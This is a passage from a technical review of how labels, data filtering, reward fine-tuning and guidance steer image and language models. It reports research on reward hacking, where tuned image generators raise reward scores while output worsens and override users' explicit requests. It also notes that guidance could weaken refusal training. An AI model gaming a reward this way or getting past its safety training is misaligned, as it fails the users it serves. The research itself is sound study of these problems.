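On the mixed text, the labelled model scored no better than the ordinary one until someone asked for a label, so almost all the improvement depends on the request. This is what we would expect if the model has learned to produce text of several qualities and the label determines which quality it produces.

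Requesting the highest label often did not give the best results. Only about 3.5% of the code documents received the top label, and they tended to follow narrow templates. When asked for "high", the code model often imported outside software that was missing from the test environment. On MBPP, another set of programming problems, this caused 11.7% of its programs to fail, compared with 4.1% for "medium-low". The judge had rated code by standards meant for prose, so "high" partly meant "looks like a polished document", a weakness that image quality tags share.

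The label also changed how the model named functions. MBPP's tests call each function by a fixed name, such as "find_Volume". When prompted with the label "high", the model trained on mixed text tended to use longer names, such as "calculate_triangular_prism_volume". With the label, 58% of its programs failed to use the required name, compared with 4% without it, and its score was 21.8 instead of 49.6. When the prompt included the required name, the model scored 59.4 with the label and 52.1 without it. Cui and colleagues used this corrected test for their other results.

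Their published scores generally use whichever label worked best, which they could learn only by running the tests. The ordinary model got the same choice of prefixes, but its training text contained none of them, so this choice probably favours the labelled model a little. Detailed criticism worked even better than a one-word label. The average rose from 53.1 to 55.7 when each document began with the judge's written comments and the prompt began with praise of the kind the judge gave good documents. The researchers also searched for the best wording of this praise, among 50 candidates.

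Labels help less when the data are already clean. In fine-tuning on three curated collections, labels raised the average by 0.8 to 1.7 points.

*Introspective X Training* also tests the effect of discarding documents with lower grades. Cui and colleagues continued training a model on mathematics documents from the top grade only, the top two grades or the top three. Including more grades gave better results, and the gap widened with more training. With the top grade alone, performance began to decline past about 10²¹ arithmetic operations, probably because the model had trained on the same good documents too many times. The test shows that a strict filter can leave too little to learn from. It doesn't show that labels make the worst documents worth keeping, because every version had labels and none included the two worst grades.

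### Enough computation to use everything

A model might not need labels to benefit from poor text. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on raw text from Common Crawl, a public copy of the web, and on filtered versions of the same text. Their five filters kept between 2% and 50% of the text. The simplest kept only English pages or removed repetitive ones, while the strictest combined many such rules with a quality classifier.

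They measured each model's *loss* on cleaner collections of text. Loss is the average of −log p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. With little training, raw text gave the worst results. But for models with at least 330 million weights, it gave better results than all five filters after enough training. The smallest model, with 15 million weights, showed no sign of ever doing better when trained on raw text than when trained on text from the looser filters.

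These experiments simulate a future in which computation is plentiful and text is scarce. The main comparison started with 670 million tokens, of which the strictest filter left about 14 million. When Mohri and colleagues used larger collections, models needed more passes over the raw text before it gave better results than filtered text. To do better than with RefinedWeb, one of the stricter filters, a model with a billion weights needed about one pass through 670 million raw tokens, but about ten passes through 10 billion. They extend the trend to the 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl and estimate that raw text would become the better choice at about 10³⁰ operations, some 2,000 times the 5 × 10²⁶ or so they give for the largest training runs. This estimate is very uncertain because Common Crawl is also 24,000 times the size of the largest collection they tested.

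Even when Mohri and colleagues deliberately added junk to the training text, it did little lasting harm. The junk was either pages of random letters or web pages with their words shuffled. Small models got worse, but a model with 330 million weights eventually did better with most amounts of shuffled text than without it. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" near "Paris", so the model can learn that they are connected.

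A simple mathematical model suggests why size matters. Suppose a linear network has to learn several unrelated tasks, some useful and some junk, whose inputs never overlap. If the network can represent r separate patterns, the lowest error it can reach is

error = σ²_{r+1} + σ²_{r+2} + … + noise

where σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the strengths of the patterns in the data, from strongest to weakest. Suppose two useful patterns have strengths 3 and 1 and a junk pattern has strength 2. A network with room for two patterns learns the strengths 3 and 2 and loses a useful pattern to the junk. With room for three, it learns everything, and the junk costs nothing.

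This requires the network to identify which kind of text it is processing. Mohri and colleagues found that the model trained with shuffled pages lost its advantage when they measured only the first token of each document, where there is no earlier text to use. After the first token, the opening of the document acts much like a label. This may explain how large models work without explicit labels on these tests, where the text is recognizably clean.

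A model with low loss on good text will not necessarily write good text by default. If it fits raw web pages well, it also gives junk about as much probability as junk has in the data, so someone still has to steer it toward the better text. Mohri and colleagues did not test labels, so their result is an argument against removing text but not against labelling it.

They also expect false statements to be worse than noise. A model trained often enough on the claim that Copenhagen is the capital of France should learn it, because the claim looks like any other factual sentence. In a small search of Common Crawl for four academic subjects, pages supporting the correct answer to a question outnumbered those contradicting it by at least ten to one. This is reassuring for well-known facts but is little evidence about disputed ones.

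When computation is limited, filtering for quality still helps. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained models with 1.5 billion weights on C4, a collection of web text that had already gone through basic cleaning. Removing the 9% of text that a classifier rated lowest improved question answering by 2.5% on average, and removing more than half still improved it by 0.7%. But models trained on the filtered text also generated more toxic text. They found that documents with toxic language often scored well for quality. Books, for example, are well edited but contain more profanity and sex than most web pages.

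### When the aim is to remove an ability

All of this assumes that the developer wants the model to learn as much as it usefully can from the data. With dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon, the developer wants to keep the model from learning it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for such knowledge, because their models were too small to show dangerous abilities. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping everything else, including biology.

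A classifier marked the medical tokens in the training text. The researchers either hid those tokens behind a blank marker or left them visible but did not train the model to predict them. For comparison, they removed whole documents. Filtering by token wastes much less text. An article about hydroponic farming may mention *E. coli* and salmonella in a single sentence, and a document filter has to either keep that sentence or throw away the whole article.

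To express the results as a slowdown, Rathi and Radford measured each filtered model's loss on medical text and calculated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to do equally well. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, hiding the medical tokens caused a 7,000-fold slowdown, meaning an unfiltered model could match it with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing documents caused a slowdown of about 30-fold. Both effects grew with model size. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. Token filtering slightly reduced their performance in biology and had no noticeable effect in other subjects.

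These findings are compatible with the case for keeping everything, because both follow from the fact that a language model learns from whatever it is trained on, including poor or incidental text. This helps when the developer wants the model to be better at mathematics, but it is a danger when the developer wants the model to know nothing about medicine. Labelling can't keep a model ignorant, because the model has to learn what follows a "bad" marker in order to use it, and anyone who can choose the marker can then ask for that material. A developer who only wants cleaner output may accept this risk, since insults are easy to find elsewhere, but the same risk defeats the purpose of labelling instructions for a weapon.

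For the same reason, the classifier's mistakes matter more when data is removed than when it is labeled. Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's decisions and found that even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. They could compensate for a poor classifier by removing far more text, but this made the models worse at everything else. They also warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous ability from the few examples that slip through, although their experiments showed no sign of this.

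Filtering was harder to undo than unlearning. When the researchers fine-tuned their largest models on medical text, both the filtered and unlearned models eventually caught up with the unfiltered one, but the model trained with the tokens hidden needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as the one that had unlearned medicine after training. Filtering doesn't stop a user from supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt, and Rathi and Radford recommend using it together with other safeguards.

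### Recognising what the model has not read

Filtering can also remove knowledge that a model needs in order to behave well. When Longpre and colleagues removed more of the toxic documents from the training text, the models produced less toxic text but became worse at detecting toxic language, even after fine-tuning for that task. The best detectors came from the reverse filter, which removed the *least* toxic documents. An ordinary toxicity filter is therefore counterproductive for a company that wants to moderate online comments. The strictest filter also hurt unrelated question answering by 2.7%, though this may only reflect the loss of 39% of the data.

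Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, found a similar problem with harmful requests. They graded web text for harm from 0 (safe) to 5, trained models with 1.7 billion weights on different selections, and then taught all of them to refuse harmful requests. At first almost all the models refused. After further fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems, some of that training wore off. The table shows how often harmful requests then succeeded:

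| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Everything, unchanged | 38.8% |
| Only text graded 0 | 43.8% |
| Adding rewritten versions of text graded 1–3 | 33.6% |
| Adding refusals based on text graded 4–5 | 25.1% |
| Adding moral lessons based on the same harmful material | 20.0% |
| Full method, with harmfulness tags | 8.4% |

Maini and colleagues conclude that a model that has never read unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. This explanation is plausible but not proven, because the difference between the top two rows is modest and the safest text also covers a narrower range of subjects. The gains from the rewritten text are larger. For example, the rewriting turned a page about a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong.

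Rathi and Radford's results seem to contradict this. They trained their models to refuse medical questions while still answering ordinary ones, and the model with hidden medical tokens refused about twice as often as the unfiltered model. They suggest that it only had to notice that the words were unfamiliar. In support of this, their filtered models could still tell medical text from other text, but were worse than the unfiltered model at telling neurology from infectious disease. This shortcut doesn't work for toxic language, which consists largely of ordinary words used in a hostile way, because a model trained on polite text has read nearly all of those words.

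It also matters whether filtering removes whole documents or individual tokens. The model trained without medical documents learned to refuse badly, turning down ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Maini and colleagues also selected whole documents, so their result is closer to that of the document-filtered model than to that of token filtering. The two papers also measure different things. Maini and colleagues count a harmful request as successful if the model goes along with it, whereas Rathi and Radford mainly measured whether the model knew enough to answer correctly. A filtered model could be more willing to help with something dangerous and less able to do it.

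The harmfulness tags in the last row of Maini and colleagues' table bring labelling back in, but in a different form from Korbak and colleagues' markers. During pretraining, they inserted a warning tag at random places in harmful text, making up 5% of its length. Nobody asks for a "safe" label when the model writes. Instead, the model's own tendency to predict the tag serves as an alarm:

1. The sampler keeps several possible continuations of the text and extends each by one token in several ways.
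2. For each result, it computes the probability that the next token would be the warning tag.
3. It discards the half with the highest probabilities.
4. It keeps the most likely of the rest and repeats the process.

This method resembles classifier guidance, except that the language model itself acts as the classifier, and the sampler rejects bad continuations instead of pushing away from them. It works only if the model was trained on enough harmful text to predict the tag correctly, so removing all such text from the training data would have stopped it from working.

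Early labels appeared to work better, as in Korbak and colleagues' experiments. When Maini and colleagues pretrained a model normally and added the tags only during fine-tuning, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with about 8% when the tags were used from the start. The difference probably overstates the value of early tagging, because the model with early tags also seems to have had the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons, which had already lowered the figure to 20%.

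Users who run the model themselves can leave out the check for the warning tag, just as they can leave out guidance in an image generator, but some of the protection is in the weights. Before any fine-tuning, harmful prompts succeeded 44% of the time with the ordinary model and 11% of the time with the safety-pretrained one.

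## Does fine-tuning on preferences do the same thing as guidance?

Developers can also use *reinforcement learning* to change a trained model without altering the training data. The model generates outputs, a reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In theory, this training can have the same target distribution as guidance.

### A reward with a penalty is a tilt

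Training on the reward alone has a bad optimum. The average reward is highest when the model produces only its best-scoring output, so a model trained to that point would draw the same picture every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. If p is the original model's distribution and q is the tuned model's, training maximises

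E_q[r(x)] − β · KL(q ‖ p)

Here E_q means the average over the tuned model's outputs, r(x) is the reward, and β sets the size of the penalty. KL(q ‖ p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log q(x) − log p(x) over the same outputs. Putting the two averages together gives

−β · E_q[log q(x) − log(p(x) · exp(r(x)/β))]

Dividing p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) by its total, Z, turns it into a probability distribution, q*. The objective then equals −β · KL(q ‖ q*) + β log Z. Only the first term depends on q, and a divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best tuned model is therefore

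q*(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

If the reward is the log-probability of a label, r(x) = log p(c | x), and β = 1/γ, then the exponential becomes p(c | x)^γ and the optimum is the tilted distribution, proportional to p(x) · p(c | x)^γ. Halving the penalty weight β therefore has the same effect as doubling the guidance scale γ.

In the earlier collection, 5% of the pictures are good, and the labeller tags good ones "good" with probability 0.9 and bad ones with probability 0.1. The rewards are log 0.9 = −0.11 for good pictures and log 0.1 = −2.30 for bad ones. With β = 0.5, the original model scores −2.19 on the objective. A model that drew only good pictures would score −1.60, because the penalty would offset part of the gain in reward. The best possible score, −1.50, comes from a model that draws good pictures 81% of the time, the same share that the tilted distribution gave at γ = 2.

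Korbak and colleagues wrote about language models, but their argument applies to any generator. They interpret the result as Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They also separate the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to approximate the target, while guidance adjusts the sampler. Bradley and Nakkiran proved that guided samplers miss the target even when every prediction is perfect. Fine-tuning has no such built-in error, but it has to find the right weights.

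Researchers have also used the link in the other direction. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) treats classifier guidance and reinforcement learning within one framework. *Adding Conditional Control to Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) fine-tunes an already trained model to obey a new condition.

But many rewards don't correspond to a clear condition. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) gives an example of one that does, a reward of 1 if a picture contains a cat and 0 otherwise. By the formula above, this multiplies the odds of a cat by exp(1/β), or about 22,000 at β = 0.1, which is nearly the same as conditioning on the picture containing a cat. A reward for how beautiful people find a picture is harder to translate into a condition. The model might learn to depict a more beautiful world or just learn what these particular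 judges like.

### Training without the penalty

The derivation assumes that training includes the penalty and continues to the optimum. In practice, developers often use a weak penalty or none, and rely on stopping early to keep the model close to the original.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* cites experiments on language models that compared early stopping with an explicit penalty for moving away from the original model. At the same distance from the original model, the penalty gave a higher reward-model score than early stopping, but not higher true quality. The paper concludes that either method may restrain fine-tuning well enough, though it acknowledges that the mathematical result doesn't strictly cover early stopping.

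For image generators the gap between theory and practice is wide. Many developers now use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which came from language models. For each prompt, the model draws a group of pictures, and each picture's advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes pictures with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025) adapted this to image and video models in *DanceGRPO*. They leave out the penalty by default because they saw little difference without it. The formula for the optimum then no longer applies, because it divides by β, which is now zero.

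Their own results show what can go wrong. They trained the image generator FLUX on HPS v2.1, one of the reward models that favour attractive faces, and then on HPS v2.1 together with a CLIP score, which measures how well the picture matches the prompt. GenEval, in the last column, tests whether a picture shows the right objects in the right colours, numbers and positions.

| Training reward | HPS v2.1 | CLIP score | GenEval |
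|---|---|---|---|
| None (original FLUX) | 0.304 | 0.405 | 0.659 |
| HPS v2.1 | 0.372 | 0.376 | 0.561 |
| HPS v2.1 and CLIP | 0.343 | 0.427 | 0.687 |

With HPS v2.1 as the only reward, the pictures scored higher but followed the prompt less well, and Xue and colleagues describe them as unnaturally "oily". Adding the second reward corrected most of this but reduced the gain in HPS v2.1. According to the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), image models are more prone than language models to raising the reward in ways that make the output worse.

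### Changing the penalty after training

If fine-tuning and guidance aim at the same kind of distribution, a developer should be able to adjust one with the other. Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance*, do this by running the original and the tuned model side by side. At each denoising step, both receive the same noisy picture and the same prompt, and the sampler combines their scores:

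s_guided = (1 − w) · s_original + w · s_tuned

This is the guidance formula again, with the original model supplying the reference prediction. At w = 0 the sampler uses the original model, at w = 1 it uses the tuned one, and above 1 it exaggerates whatever tuning changed. The formula aims at p_original(x)^(1−w) · p_tuned(x)^w. If the tuned model has reached its optimum, p_original(x) · exp(r(x)/β), the product becomes

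p_original(x) · exp(w · r(x)/β)

Setting w therefore has the same effect on the target as retraining with a penalty of β/w. In the example with 81% good pictures, w = 1.5 would raise the share to 97%, and w = 0.5 would lower it to 32%.

The method followed this prediction closely in a small test with single numbers, where the data formed two humps and the reward favoured the smaller one. The results on large image models are more useful. One test used a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that GRPO had trained to render text correctly:

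| w | Accuracy of the text in the picture | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 54.3% | 5.40 |
| 0.4 | 78.5% | 5.28 |
| 1 (tuned model) | 88.6% | 5.20 |
| 1.6 | 91.0% | 5.13 |
| 2.8 | 93.0% | 5.00 |

A user who needs a legible poster can choose a high w, and a user who cares more about looks can choose a low w. On another version of the same model, tuned for human preference, w = 1.4 beat the plain tuned model on 75% of prompts when scored by PickScore, but on only 54% when scored by ImageReward. Extrapolation also helps only up to a point. For a model trained to draw pictures that are hard to compress, the compression ratio rose from 1.35 at w = 1 to 1.43 at w = 1.6, then fell to 1.37 at w = 3.

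The theory explains these results only in part. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that real tuned models may not have reached the optimum, that GRPO's optimum has a different form, and that their method inherits the sampling error of ordinary guidance. Several of their best results come from GRPO models, so mixing the two models evidently works outside the conditions of the proof, but w = 2 can't be assumed to mean exactly half the penalty.

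### A good model minus a bad one

Extrapolation also lets a developer train less. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Jiang, Wen and Liu, 2026) tunes the model with only a short, gentle round of DPO, then uses guidance to amplify the change. The short training is meant to move the model in a useful direction before it overfits. In a toy example with eight clusters of points, half of them preferred, ordinary DPO eventually lost some of the preferred clusters as well.

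A second version does without comparisons between pairs of pictures:

1. Fine-tune one copy of the model on the pictures people preferred.
2. Fine-tune another copy on the pictures they rejected.
3. At each denoising step, take the original model's score and add w times the difference between the two copies' scores.

Both copies are trained with the ordinary denoising loss, so neither has to learn to avoid anything. The avoidance comes from the subtraction during sampling. Diffusion-NPO also trains a model on people's dislikes, but uses it as the reference for ordinary guidance.

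Jiang and colleagues measured how often each method's picture beat the untuned model's for the same prompt, so 50% means no improvement. The table gives the average over six automatic scores and two sets of prompts. SPO is another preference method, which updates its reward models during training.

| Main model | Alone | With a lightly tuned model | With good minus bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 50.0% | 70.3% | 70.8% |
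| Stable Diffusion XL after DPO | 65.2% | 74.8% | 71.2% |
| Stable Diffusion XL after SPO | 76.9% | 80.6% | 82.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 50.0% | 63.7% | 68.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 after DPO | 63.8% | 66.1% | 71.6% |

On Stable Diffusion XL, guiding the original model beat ordinary DPO, and guidance improved every model that already had preference training. The second result is more surprising, because Jiang and colleagues had trained the guiding copies from the original model and simply attached them to the preference-trained models. But SPO without guidance beat both DPO and the guided original model, so a better training method can matter more than the choice between training and guidance.

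The scores rose with the guidance weight up to about 6 and then fell. Very high weights produced less natural and eventually chaotic pictures, although copies with less training declined more slowly. These comparisons used only automatic judges, some with known biases, so they are weaker evidence that people would like the pictures more.

A developer may not need to train a bad model. *Contrastive Gradient Guidance for Test-Time Multi-Preference Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2026) subtracts existing community models that show an unwanted trait, such as a strong style. These are much easier to find than models that reliably avoid the trait. But the earlier experiments with mismatched references suggest that if the community model differs from the main one in many other ways, the subtraction will exaggerate those differences too.

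### Training guidance into the weights

The methods so far use guidance to adjust a tuned model. *MCLR* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model to produce guided-looking pictures without guidance. It starts from a fault in ordinary conditional models. When such a model generates pictures of two different classes from the same starting noise, the pictures often share a layout and differ too little in the features that distinguish the classes.

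A higher FID between two classes means that they are further apart. Over 28 pairs of ImageNet classes, the average FID was 298 for real photographs but only 250 for pictures from a diffusion model without guidance. Guidance at γ = 2 raised the model's average to 311, slightly above that of real photographs.

Their training method adds a second term to the usual denoising loss. The network should predict well when it receives a picture with the right label, and badly when the picture belongs to another class. In the idealised version, the best distribution is proportional to

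p(x | c) + η · (p(x | c) − p(x))

with any negative values set to zero. The number η plays the part of γ − 1. Suppose the pictures in a class are of three kinds, with shares of 30%, 60% and 10%, while the same kinds make up 10%, 60% and 30% of the whole collection. At η = 1 the formula gives 50, 60 and −10, so the shares become 45%, 55% and 0%. The tilted distribution at γ = 2 would give 59%, 39% and 2%. Both favour what is typical of the class, but the tilt multiplies by a ratio, which can become enormous for pictures that are rare in the collection as a whole.

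Li and colleagues also prove that if the second term gives more weight to pictures from other classes that are easily mistaken for the wanted class, the score that minimises the loss at every noise level is exactly the guided score. A network that reached this minimum would behave just like the guided sampler, flaws included, whereas the result for reward training concerns the tilted distribution that guided samplers miss. Li and colleagues' argument also covers autoguidance if the good examples come from a stronger model and the bad ones from a weaker model.

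In practice they trained with equal weights, so the exact result doesn't apply to the models they tested. For comparison, they adapted DPO so that pictures of the wanted class counted as preferred and pictures of other classes as rejected. The optimum of that method has the form of a tilted distribution. The table gives the FID with DINOv2 features, which they used because the ordinary FID barely registered visible improvements in their strongest models:

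| Model | No guidance | CFG | Adapted DPO | MCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S, 64 × 64 | 95.2 | 43.8 | 61.0 | 52.7 |
| EDM2-L, 512 × 512 | 67.7 | 39.9 | 51.9 | 42.5 |
| SiT-XL/2, 256 × 256 | 184.4 | 50.2 | 47.2 | 46.0 |

On EDM2-L, MCLR achieved most of the improvement that guidance gives, with 63 runs of the network per picture instead of 126. Like guidance, it also reduced variety, with recall falling from 0.61 to 0.49, slightly below the 0.51 with guidance. Longer training reduced variety further. The length of training acts much like a guidance scale, except that the developer sets it once for all users.

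### When the user wants an ugly picture

These methods all assume that the reward or label represents what the user wants. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested what happens when it doesn't. They chose two to four visual qualities, such as lighting, colour, detail or emotion, for each of 300 captions of everyday scenes. A language model then rewrote each caption to ask for what human raters would usually mark down, for example murky light, clashing colours or a frightened face. Artists ask for such things deliberately, and the researchers cite Edvard Munch's *The Scream*. It scores 5.23 on the reward model HPSv3, while polished AI-generated pictures often score 10 to 15.

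Each image generator produced two images of every scene, one from the ordinary caption and one from the rewritten caption. If the generator followed the request, the second image should match the rewritten caption better than the first image does. A large vision-language model rated how well the images matched. The same model had written the captions, which might have biased its ratings, but they agreed strongly with human ratings.

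The clearest failure was DanceFlux, a version of FLUX-dev tuned by DanceGRPO with HPS v2.1 and CLIP scores. In about 64% of cases, the picture meant to be unconventional matched the request no better than the ordinary picture. Its success rate was significantly lower than the base model's. The same was true of Playground, an aesthetically tuned relative of Stable Diffusion XL, but not of a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium tuned on PickScore.

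A second measure shows how far each model moved away from conventional beauty when asked. HPSv3 scored both pictures against the ordinary caption, so a larger drop suggests that the model made a bigger change:

| Model | What its developers tuned it for | Drop in HPSv3 score |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX-dev | Base model for this comparison | 3.2 |
| DanceFlux | General preference and prompt match | 1.1 |
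| PrefFlux | Following complex prompts | 2.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Base model for this comparison | 5.2 |
| Its GenEval version | Getting objects and positions right | 4.9 |
| Its PickScore version | General preference | 2.8 |

Reinforcement learning for following prompts did little harm, while training for general preference cut the drop by about half or more. The choice of reward therefore matters more than whether a model was fine-tuned. Another relative, Flux Krea, was tuned to one team's taste instead of an average taste, and its score dropped by 4.4. But it came from a rawer version of FLUX, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its tuning.

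The formula for the optimum shows how a reward can override a prompt. Suppose someone asks for a blurred photograph, and the original model draws a blurred one 90% of the time. If the reward for a sharp picture is higher by 4 and β = 1, tuning multiplies the odds of a sharp picture by e⁴, or about 55. The tuned model then draws a sharp picture 86% of the time for the same prompt.

Guo and colleagues tested whether reward models score pictures this way. Each model had to pick which of two pictures better fitted the rewritten caption. HPSv3 chose correctly only 38% of the time, which is worse than chance. BLIP, an image-text matching network with no preference training, was right 97% of the time. CLIP reached 91%, PickScore 85% and ImageReward 76%. The picture made from the rewritten caption was usually the correct answer, so a model could score well just by favouring ugly pictures. On a measure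 that corrects for this kind of bias, where guessing gives 0.5, BLIP still scored 0.89 and HPSv3 0.39. Since a small network like BLIP could do the task, difficult captions do not explain HPSv3's failure.

The bias extended to emotions. The researchers edited pictures of happy people to make them look angry, afraid or sad, then had models choose between the original and edited pictures for a prompt requesting the negative emotion. HPSv3 picked the angry picture 19% of the time, while BLIP picked it 96% of the time. DanceFlux showed the same bias toward happy faces. On a scale from 0 to 1, BLIP rated DanceFlux's happy faces 0.61 for showing the requested emotion and its angry faces 0.27, while FLUX-dev scored about 0.5 on both.

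Most people want attractive pictures, so pleasing the majority is arguably a sensible default. Guo and colleagues accept that a model may favour popular taste when the user expresses no preference, but they object to a model that overrides an explicit request. Doing so fails people with unusual aims and, they argue, also pushes them toward the majority's taste by presenting the prettier picture as the correct one. They also dispute the defence that blur and bad lighting are simply faults. They reply that, of the qualities they tested, only lack of clarity might count as a technical fault, and photographers often use blur on purpose.

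They add that users need not choose between the two. Google's Nano Banana makes high-quality conventional pictures, yet its HPSv3 score fell by 9.4 when the prompt asked for something else. This is their strongest point because it counters the claim that catering to a minority must harm the majority. It doesn't show how to get the same result from a smaller open model, and Google hasn't published how it tuned Nano Banana. The versions trained to follow prompts are better evidence of how to do that.

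### Who can change the setting

The theory treats β and γ as the same setting, but they belong to different people. The developer fixes β during training, while whoever runs the sampler chooses γ for each picture. The table counts runs of the network per denoising step, before adding ordinary guidance for the prompt:

| Method | Runs per step | Strength adjustable afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuned model | 1 | No |
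| MCLR | 1 | No |
| Original and tuned model mixed | 2 | Yes |
| Original model plus good minus bad | 3 | Yes |

Methods that mix models also need more memory because they keep two or three sets of weights available. A company that generates millions of pictures may prefer to pay for training once. It can also tune the guidance first and then train a model to reproduce the guided output. Jiang and colleagues trained a single network to reproduce the combined output of their three. It still did better on automatic scores than the other fine-tuned models in the comparison, but the strength of its guidance can no longer be adjusted.

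In the blurred photograph example, a user who has both models can undo part of the tuning. Mixing them at w = 0.5 lowers the chance of an unwanted sharp picture from 86% to 45%, and w = 0 returns it to the original 10%. Someone with only the tuned model can still reword the prompt, or put words such as "sharp" and "beautiful" in the negative prompt if the service allows it, but those words have to counteract a preference that is already in the weights.

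## Does guidance steer language models and agents?

The guidance formula needs only two predictions from the same model, one with the condition and one without, so it also works outside image generation. At each step a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a log-probability of coming next, and guidance combines these scores with and without the prompt c:

log p̂(w | text) = log p(w | text) + γ · (log p(w | c, text) − log p(w | text))

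Here w is a candidate token and "text" is what the model has written so far. The sampler rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1, then draws a token.

*Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad test of the method on language models. Its example is the prompt "Today in France," followed by "citizens were celebrating". Suppose only two tokens can come next, and the model gives "Bastille" a probability of 0.4 and "Christmas" 0.6 with the prompt, but 0.1 and 0.9 without it. At γ = 1.5, the score for "Bastille" is −2.30 + 1.5 × 1.39 = −0.22, and the score for "Christmas" is −0.11 + 1.5 × (−0.41) = −0.71. After rescaling, "Bastille" has a probability of 0.62. At γ = 3, its probability is 0.96.

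Unlike an image model, a language model needs no special training to make the unconditional prediction. Its training text starts at many different points, so the developer only has to remove the prompt.

### The first results

Sanchez and colleagues tried γ = 1.5 on three families of models from that time. The table shows accuracy without and with guidance for the smallest and largest LLaMA models, which have 7 and 65 billion weights:

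| Test | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-65B |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 73.6 → 81.3 | 79.1 → 84.0 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 66.3 → 75.4 | 95.1 → 96.6 |
| HellaSwag (plausible endings) | 73.0 → 76.9 | 84.1 → 86.3 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 73.1 → 71.8 | 84.8 → 83.0 |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 56.0 → 52.7 | 73.3 → 71.8 |
| WinoGrande (who a pronoun refers to) | 67.1 → 65.5 | 77.4 → 76.1 |

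On LAMBADA, the small guided model beat PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights that scored 77.9. LAMBADA probably suits guidance unusually well because the correct word has to fit the whole passage. The unconditional prediction started from only the last token of the passage, so guidance penalised words that merely fit that token. Guidance lowered WinoGrande accuracy for all 15 models. The paper names WinoGrande and one other test as the exceptions, but its table shows that all four LLaMA models also lost accuracy on BoolQ and TriviaQA.

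Guidance made text less varied, as it does with pictures. A small code-writing model solved 11.0% of HumanEval's programming problems on the first attempt without guidance, 11.8% at γ = 1.1 and 8.6% at γ = 2. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved 22.0%, 20.1% and 17.6%. Some hard problems that the model had occasionally solved without guidance became impossible for it with guidance. On school mathematics, guidance made the reasoning more likely to end in a readable answer, but above γ = 1.5 the reasoning got worse.

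Guidance runs the model twice per token, so a user could spend the same computation on a model twice as large. Sanchez and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two options on five of nine tests, and each did better on two of the other four. Guidance therefore saves memory for weights more than it saves computation. Sanchez, Spangher and colleagues (2024) point out in the conference version of the paper that the memory saving shrinks with long texts, because the sampler has to store intermediate results for both runs.

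### Why text needs a lower scale

Most of the useful guidance scales for language models were below 2, while text-to-image models commonly use 3 to 5 or more. Sanchez and colleagues suggest that lower scales work for text because the predictions with and without the prompt differ more than they do for images, and because rescaling over the whole vocabulary lets one large score change every token's probability.

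Strong guidance can make a nonsense token likely. Suppose the French example includes a third token, a nonsense one, with a probability of 0.0001 with the prompt and 0.000001 without it. The guided model picks this token less than 0.1% of the time at γ = 1.5, but 13% of the time at γ = 3, because guidance then multiplies its probability by the square of 100 before normalization. An ordinary language model has to continue from whatever token it drew, while an image sampler can partly repair a bad step later.

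Negative prompts allowed higher guidance scales (γ). The researchers wanted a chatbot, GPT4All, to follow unusual instructions from its developer, such as to write a sad response. They used the default instructions as the negative prompt and the edited version as the main prompt. The two differ by only a few words, so the model's predictions for them are probably close together, and a larger scale is safe. In 611 blind votes, preference for the guided answer peaked at γ = 3, where it received 75% of the votes for following the developer's instructions better. Guidance did not make the answers less relevant to the user's question.

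The conference version warns that the same effect could undermine safety training. Guidance strengthens the prompt's influence on the output, even when the prompt is a harmful request that the model would normally refuse.

### Guidance in newer models

Developers of language models have not adopted guidance as widely as developers of image models have. *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) states that guidance "is not widely adopted" for generating text with large language models, and uses it in reinforcement learning instead. The extra computation is an obvious reason, and another is that newer models follow prompts better without guidance, which leaves less for it to correct.

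Tests on reasoning models support the second reason. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, noticed that wrong answers contained more tokens at which the model was very uncertain about what came next. They measured uncertainty by entropy, −Σ p log p, which is zero when one token has all the probability. Their method works as follows:

1. The model computes the probabilities for the next token as usual.
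2. If the entropy is below a threshold, the sampler draws a token without guidance.
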